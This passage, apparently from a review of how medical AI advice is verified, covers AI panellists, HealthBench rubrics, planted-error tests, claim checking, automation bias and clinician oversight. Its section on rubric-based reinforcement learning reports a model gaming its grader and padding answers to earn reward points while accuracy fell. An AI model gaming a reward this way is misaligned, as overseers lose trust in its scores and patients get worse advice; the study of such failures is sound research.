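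Neither result shows that a panel weighs benefits and harms as a particular patient would, and its ratings already include its members' own weighing.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow. An evidence review alone takes at least six months of work if no earlier one exists. Several teams have therefore asked whether language models could replace or join the experts. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* cites experiments in which panels that included or used models reached agreement faster, but this helps only if agreement is evidence that the panel is right.

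*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared the answers of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 with expert votes at a 2025 breast cancer conference in Vienna. The conference concentrates on questions with ambiguous or conflicting evidence, and between 61 and 69 experts voted on each one. On 81 multiple-choice questions, the models picked the experts' most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time.

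| Number of options | Models' average agreement with the experts' first choice | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All questions | 58.6% | 29.8% |

The models did not do significantly better than chance on questions with only two options, though there were just 15 of these. Sentence D would be a two-option question if the options were "defer" and "don't defer".

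Agreement rose with the strength of the experts' consensus, which Oseledchyk and colleagues defined as follows:

consensus strength = 100 × (share voting for the top answer − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of options. If 60% of experts choose the top answer out of three, the strength is 40. The models matched the experts 75% to 100% of the time when the vote was nearly unanimous, but less than half the time when consensus was weak. A human expert would show a similar pattern, because the chance that a randomly chosen voter picked the top answer equals the share of the panel that picked it. Low agreement on divided questions therefore does not show that the models reasoned worse than the experts.

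One of the researchers, a breast cancer specialist, reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two models matched the panel. The specialist judged the models' reasoning inferior in 18, often because they overlooked or misread a trial, and defensible in 14. In the other eight, the models raised a good point that the panel had underweighted. Counting every disagreement with the panel's vote as an error would have hidden the 22 questions where the specialist saw merit in the models' reasoning. Another reviewer might have sorted the questions differently.

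Pantanowitz and colleagues reran a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 as the panellists. The 24 human experts had reached consensus on 141 of the 180 questions (78%), and every model reached consensus on more.

This is weak evidence that models could replace a panel. Each "panel" consisted of five answers from the same model, so its consensus mainly measures how consistent the model's answers are. Agreement with the humans increased when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied. The models date from 2024, but newer ones would have the same problem, since a model can be consistently wrong.

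Using different models helps only in part. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* asked 11 models whether they agreed with 31 expert statements on obesity drugs, but did not count their answers as independent opinions because several of the models share a design or overlapping training data. In NOHARM, reviewed advice scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the reviewer was a different model than when a model reviewed its own advice, though the strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models.

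Models may do better at scoring other systems' answers. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models and a second panel of human experts each scored cases that an expert panel had already scored. For safety, the correlation with the first panel's scores was 0.50 for the models and 0.29 for the second human panel, though the human figure comes from only 30 cases. The comparison also shows that two expert panels can agree only weakly, so a model that matches one panel might not match another.

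A jury of models can also be consistently too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that lacked some of the necessary information. The models approved of how an answer handled the uncertainty more often than the clinicians did. Counting a two-two tie as approval did not bring the jury closer to the clinicians. Requiring all four models to approve seemed to, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

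For sentence D, a jury of models could suggest questions for a human panel, such as whether the man has symptoms. If the models disagree, the checker should mark the sentence as contested and send it to a clinician. Their agreement is harder to interpret because it could reflect either good evidence or a shared gap in their training data.

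## Can expert judgment be written down in advance as a marking scheme?

Convening a panel for every AI answer would take far too long. Physicians can instead write one rubric per question, listing what a good answer should contain, and a model can then mark any number of answers against it. A panel rates actions, but a rubric can also cover how firmly an answer words its advice, and which questions for the patient and which warnings it includes.

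### How HealthBench works

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, produced by 262 physicians from 60 countries, with about 11 criteria per conversation. Physicians wrote most of the criteria, each for one specific conversation. Another 34 criteria are shared across many conversations, and each applies where at least two thirds of the physicians consulted agreed that it was relevant.

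Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A model, GPT-4.1, takes the criteria one at a time and decides whether the answer meets each one. Then:

score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists what the rubrics assess, including accuracy, completeness and "appropriate escalation", which means telling people when to seek care. The table shows an invented rubric for the 67-year-old man's question, applied to sentences A to D.

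| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that starting an anticoagulant is reasonable but not essential | 6 | No |
| Tells him to call an ambulance at once if his face droops or his speech slurs | 6 | No |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes |
| Gives his CHA2DS2-VASc score as 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Tells him to start treatment without presenting it as a choice | −4 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.20. The second criterion detects an omission, which decompose-and-verify can't do. It also reflects someone's judgment that advice about anticoagulants should include this warning, and that the warning matters twice as much as the risk score. The first and last criteria test modal force, which most claim checkers discard.

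HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, covers work that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as planning treatment, writing notes and finding evidence. It has 525 tasks by 190 physicians and uses GPT-5.4 as the grader. Its rubrics are much shorter, with about two criteria per task.

On July 9, 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the top scorer on HealthBench Professional, with 60.5 out of 100. The site warns against comparing this score with Anthropic's figures, which come from a different scoring method. On HealthBench Hard, a set of the more difficult conversations, the site lists the same model at 33.1 as of June 26. Both scores are adjusted for answer length.

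### Do physicians agree on the marks?

For part of HealthBench, physicians marked answers, so their marks can be compared with one another and with the grader's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, each a yes or no on one item, meaning one criterion for one answer. Two physicians marked most items. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

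The markers agreed less than those figures suggest. They marked 77% of items as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

As a grader, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. It scores 0.709 against the physicians' marks on macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. GPT-4.1's result is respectable, but it also means that a rubric score reflects much of the physicians' disagreement.

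Missing information seems to cause more of that disagreement than open medical questions do. Physicians split on 28.0% of items when the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed, on 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain, and on 13.2% when neither was a problem. Medical uncertainty may add little disagreement because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree on whether an answer admits the uncertainty. They would probably disagree less about a criterion for sentence D if the case stated whether the man has symptoms. However, these categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest.

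### Thirteen kinds of planted error

A rubric score should fall when an answer becomes dangerous. Farrow and colleagues tested this with answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 HealthBench questions. Another model, which had not seen the rubric, added a single error to a copy of each answer and left the rest unchanged. Automatic checks rejected edits that were too large, trivial or clumsy. The benchmark's usual grader then marked both versions. The team repeated the test on HealthBench Professional and on LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from online medical cases.

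Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked whether the errors mattered. Two reviewers examined each of 117 pairs of answers. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most disagreements were about errors that added something without contradicting the original advice, such as an invented study cited for a correct statistic.

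| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tied | Altered answer scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Discrimination is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the version with a planted error, plus half the share of ties. Guessing would give 0.5. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, so the planted errors most often left the score unchanged.

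The next table gives the HealthBench results for each kind of error. The second column is the share of the 18 reviews per kind in which the reviewer said the error could change care. The third is the share of altered answers where no question-specific criterion covered the altered content, as judged by a majority of three models.

| Planted error | Could change care | No criterion covers it | Discrimination |
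|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage: sends a patient to urgent care needlessly | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
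| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |
| Failure to ask for information (only 6 pairs) | 56% | 33% | 0.335 |

Reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, yet the rubrics barely detected them. The third column suggests why. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer must send the patient to hospital, but can't list every dose and cut-off that an answer might get wrong. If the answer to the 67-year-old man had also told him to take ten times the usual dose of apixaban, it would still have scored 0.20 on the invented rubric.

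On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better discrimination, because irrelevant criteria broke ties in either direction. Even criteria about the altered dose reached a discrimination of only 0.616 when taken one at a time.

Farrow and colleagues also added the 13 kinds of error to the rubric as criteria. The grader then caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses and 16.7% of the wrong thresholds. The first figure overstates the grader's ability to detect fabrication. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 of the answers fabricated, apparently because it rejected any study it did not recognise.

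The choice of grader does not explain the main result. The team had three models mark another set of altered HealthBench answers, and discrimination ranged from 0.608 with GPT-4.1 to 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties were the most common outcome for all three. The study is limited because planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and because nobody verified that the original answers were free of errors.

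### Checking the same answers claim by claim

Wrong doses and invented studies are statements of fact, so a claim checker might catch them. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. They used a simplified version of SAFE, which compares claims with Google results. GPT-4.1 extracted and judged the claims. The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7% of pairs, and the checker flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed.

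It also flagged claims from 55.3% of the original answers. According to the paper's appendix, this figure comes from running the same check on the text before the error was added. If half the answers were original and half altered, only about 58% of the flags would fall on altered ones. Some of the originals may contain real mistakes, but an independent check would be needed to determine how many.

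The results varied by type of error. Each row of the table covers one type, and the last two columns show shares of the 29 to 36 pairs tested for that error.

| Planted error | Rubric discrimination | Altered answers flagged | Original answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 0.516 | 100% | 54% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 83% | 56% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 61% | 53% |
| Under-triage | 0.846 | 69% | 62% |

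The claim check adds a lot to a weak rubric score for fabricated evidence and wrong doses. It adds little for under-triage, although the only under-triage cases tested were ones the rubric had missed. A web search is poorly suited to judging whether a particular patient can safely wait. Both methods miss most wrong thresholds, at least in this small sample. The test left out omissions, some of which rubrics catch.

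The two methods therefore suit different parts of the same answer. A rubric can include judgments that claim checkers drop, such as whether the man needs an emergency warning or whether "should" is too strong. A claim check can examine a dose that no physician thought to put in the rubric. A system that uses both should report the results separately. If it averaged them, a good rubric score could hide a tenfold overdose, and the claim checker's many false alarms would make the average hard to interpret.

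Better sources might reduce those false alarms. Farrow and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with MedScore and a medical library, but MedScore split each answer into about 170 claims, compared with 36 for their own checker. Verifying that many claims would have exceeded the budget.

### When models train on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that received high rewards. If the reward is a rubric score, the model learns to meet the criteria, whether or not its answers improve in other ways.

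In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions with AI-generated rubrics. They found two separate problems.

When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the trained model learned to exploit its mistakes, for example by getting full credit for covering half of a two-part criterion. Three stronger models checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share they unanimously rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

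The other problem was the rubric itself, and using a better grader did not solve it. The same three models compared answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

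| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of the points rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is better balanced, at 76% and 23%, but it would not have revealed the decline, since the trained model's score on it rose from 0.21 to 0.32 while its overall rating fell.

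The size of that fall is uncertain. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark down long answers with several mistakes, which favoured the untrained model. The judges were also AI models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They did not test whether rebalancing the points would prevent the fall.

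If many rubrics give points for telling patients when to call an ambulance, a model trained with such a reward can earn those points by adding the same warning to every answer, including answers about acne. The warning would then no longer help the man with atrial fibrillation recognise an emergency. A rubric could subtract points for needless alarm, but its author would have to foresee that problem too.

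Researchers have begun to propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the list of criteria keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. Leaving criteria out can't penalise a wrong dose that none of them mentioned, so a developer might want to add a claim check to the reward. But if that check wrongly flagged as many sound statements as the one in the HealthBench experiment may have, the model could learn to avoid checkable statements.

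## How well does a clinician reviewing the advice perform?

Guidelines, calculations, panels and rubrics each leave some advice unverified, and the natural fallback is to let a clinician judge it. That works only if clinicians tend to agree with each other about the same advice and notice when it is wrong.

### Do clinicians agree about the same answer?

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested agreement on real questions from doctors. They took 620 questions from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool for clinicians, and had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with the names hidden. Each physician worked on questions from their own specialty. The physicians rated each pair on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and ease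 of verification, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues counted ratings one point apart as agreement. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would come that close 52% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance and here gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for ease of verification. Physicians in the NOHARM study reached 0.78 when identifying the actions in an answer. The studies used different tasks and slightly different formulas, but the results suggest that doctors can agree on what an answer recommends and still disagree about how good it is. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the two answers were about equally good.

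Length seems to have influenced the verdicts. Claude's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 7 percentage points when its answer was longer, but its losses exceeded its wins by 21 points when its answer was shorter. A longer answer can contain more useful information, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

The choice of reviewers also affects the result. OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 34 points among physicians who had an account with it and by 23 among those who did not. The company ran the survey and paid the respondents, although the researchers are not affiliated with it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose systems above specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities.

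One cardiologist's approval of sentence A is therefore weak evidence that another would approve it. Replacing the physicians with models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a three-model jury's ranking of the four systems was almost unrelated to the physicians' ranking.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also agree with each other because they all accepted the same mistake from the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

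*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
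|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column.

Errors in AI advice can mislead even physicians trained to evaluate it critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. All of them could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had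 planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points. The comparison group had error-free AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

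*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue, found a much lower rate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. However, the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of the decision threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those switches were mistakes. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

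Citations are meant to protect reviewers by letting them check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own.

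When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. Physicians who already found CORA convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who had been wrong were also more likely to adopt CORA's correct answer when they found a supportive citation (77% of the time, compared with 34% without one).

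A warning can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging for the use of automated checkers, which could supply the traffic light. But a green light on a wrong answer might make reviewers even less likely to question it, and the trial's overall result doesn't rule that out.

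### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Chanda and colleagues' counts also show how hard it is to supervise a system that is usually right. The table compares the physicians' results with those of three simple rules, calculated from the published figures.

| What the physician does | Right answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 521 (70.8%) |
| What the 46 physicians actually did | 608 (82.6%) |
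| Always accepts CORA's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| Picks the right answer whenever either has it | 692 (94.0%) |

CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 cases, and the reverse was true in 48, so overruling CORA at every disagreement would lower accuracy. Always deferring to it would make the review pointless. Review improves on the model's accuracy only if reviewers object mainly when the model is wrong, and these physicians did not do so often enough.

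CORA was wrong 92 times. In 44 of those cases, the physician also started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. In another 17, the physician started with the right answer but abandoned it. The final answer after review was right in only the remaining 31 cases, about one in three. Physicians' initial answers were right on 71% of all questions but on only 52% of those that CORA got wrong, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

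These were exam-style questions. With a real patient, a reviewer may have information that the model was not given, such as how the man with atrial fibrillation feels when he climbs stairs.

Results were similar in the physician arm of the BMJ Best Practice study. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 cases, one physician per case, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. Adherence to the reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0%.

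| Type of case | Cases | Adherence alone | Adherence with AI | Plans left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 95 | 61% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Emergency or general hospital | 52 | 52% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Specialist | 53 | 30% | 60% | 7.5% |

The physicians changed their plans most often in specialist cases, where they were least able to judge the AI's advice. This mostly helped, because the advice was mostly good. Across all 200 cases, 51 plans moved to a better grade and six to a worse one, with five of those six in primary care. The physicians did not accept all of the advice, and one rejected a recommendation to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

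The gain of nearly 20 points is probably larger than the improvement in care, because the automated grader gives higher scores to long, complete lists. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

A randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors can also use too little of an AI's advice. Each of the 101 generalist physicians handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its sound recommendations out of their plans.

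If the physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's. So the physicians contributed useful actions that the model had missed. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the benefit of combining the two, because a physician may leave out minor advice on purpose.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two other trials with similar results, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis. Doctors in both trials did better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination didn't automatically beat the AI alone in either. A doctor's review therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer than the AI's original.

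### Approving a draft before the patient sees it

In these studies the doctor was solving the case with help, whereas a reviewer of AI advice more often approves or corrects a finished draft. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews the patient but must not give a diagnosis or personal advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later edits both and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

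The researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Across 60 scenarios with patient actors, the reviewing physicians approved better decisions when g-AMIE had prepared the case. Reviewing its drafts also took less time than full consultations had in earlier work. The clinicians in the comparison groups were not used to interviewing patients without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them.

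This result measures the draft and the review together. The final decision may be good almost entirely because the draft was good, so the result doesn't show how many errors the reviewer would catch. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors in the drafts, as Qazi and colleagues did.

The review screen shows the whole conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so a physician can compare the draft with what the patient said. This layout is less helpful for catching omissions. In the example that Vedadi and colleagues publish, the note doesn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital, and a transcript of the conversation wouldn't necessarily remind the reviewer of that.

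### Can patients' outcomes settle the question?

Because reviewers can disagree and be misled, one alternative is to judge the advice by how patients do. The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI tool reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an earlier study of the tool in 39,849 visits, which reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

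Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there, to work with or without the tool. Experts reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

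The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. Patients were spread unevenly across clinics, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

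Better plans may still have helped some patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also short, and many patients recover from minor infections whatever the clinician prescribes.

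Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 red alerts. The clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of those decisions unjustified, and at least 634 of them must have involved advice it had rated as good. In this setting, the reviewers' main fault was relying too little on the AI, the opposite of automation bias.

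Outcomes can therefore test a system's advice over many thousands of patients, but they can't settle a dispute about one recommendation. Suppose the 67-year-old man declines apixaban and has no stroke for a year. The same would happen to about 993 in 1,000 such men if the Swedish estimate of their risk is right, and to about 973 if the Taiwanese estimate is right. His year without a stroke is therefore very weak evidence about which estimate is right, and even weaker evidence about whether he was right to decline the drug.

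A stroke is about four times as likely under the Taiwanese estimate as under the Swedish one, so if he has one, that is some evidence that his risk was high. It doesn't show that declining the drug was wrong, because a choice that was sensible given what was known can still turn out badly. Nobody can observe what would have happened to him on the drug. At the Swedish risk, a trial would have to follow about 6,700 men like him for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that anticoagulants prevent two thirds of strokes.

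### How rules allocate review

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the conditions explained in the Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance, health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption covers tools for professionals, so it would not apply to a chatbot that tells the 67-year-old man himself to start apixaban.

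The condition concerns what a clinician can review, not how well the review works. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians hardly agreed on which of two answers was easier to verify. Chanda and colleagues' physicians could read CORA's sources and still saw support for wrong answers. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

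Rules could also require less review as experience with a system grows. Suppose an AI prescribes acne creams from a short list. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Simple probability shows what those numbers can detect. The table assumes one decision per patient and a reviewer who recognises every error.

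| Patients reviewed | Chance of finding an error if 1 decision in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

If the reviewer recognises only one error in three, as in the CORA study, the 63% falls to 28%. The first 100 patients can therefore pass with no detected errors even if the error rate is fairly high. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the short list limits the damage from a wrong choice. The same schedule would be a poor choice for anticoagulants, because a rare mistake, such as recommending apixaban for a patient with a mechanical heart valve, could kill someone long after full review had ended.

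### What should a reviewer of the four sentences see?

A screen that shows only the AI's answer and an "approve" button encourages automation bias. A reviewer needs the information that could disprove each sentence and a question specific enough to answer.

| Sentence | What to show | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| (A) "You should start apixaban." | The guideline's exact recommendation, grade and edition, and his heart valves, kidney function and other medicines | Does anything rule apixaban out, and is "should" too firm? |
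| (B) "The benefits of anticoagulation outweigh the bleeding risk." | Both stroke estimates, the bleeding rates, and the weight at which the verdict changes | Which estimate suits him, and how does he compare a bleed with a stroke? |
| (C) "Your CHA2DS2-VASc score is 1." | The points for each risk factor, and the test or record entry behind each zero | Has anyone checked him for diabetes and high blood pressure? |
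| (D) "It is reasonable to defer catheter ablation." | His symptoms, the guideline's criteria for ablation as a first treatment, and any panel ratings | Does he meet those criteria, and does he want the procedure? |

The reviewer should see the relevant passage from each source as well as its title, because a plausible citation can make a wrong answer look well supported. The passage should say which patients it covers, so that the reviewer can notice if they are at much higher risk than this man. To catch omissions, the reviewer also needs a separate on-screen list of what advice on anticoagulants should contain.

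It would also be sensible to have the reviewer record a brief view of the case before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital can then track each change of mind and measure how often its reviewers give up a right answer or ignore good advice. This doesn't prevent automation bias, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned correct answers.

Finally, the form should include "I can't judge this" as an answer. A general practitioner may be able to confirm the man's symptoms and medicines but not to judge whether he is a good candidate for ablation. Sending sentence D to a heart rhythm specialist would then be more useful than recording an approval from someone who had just trusted the model.
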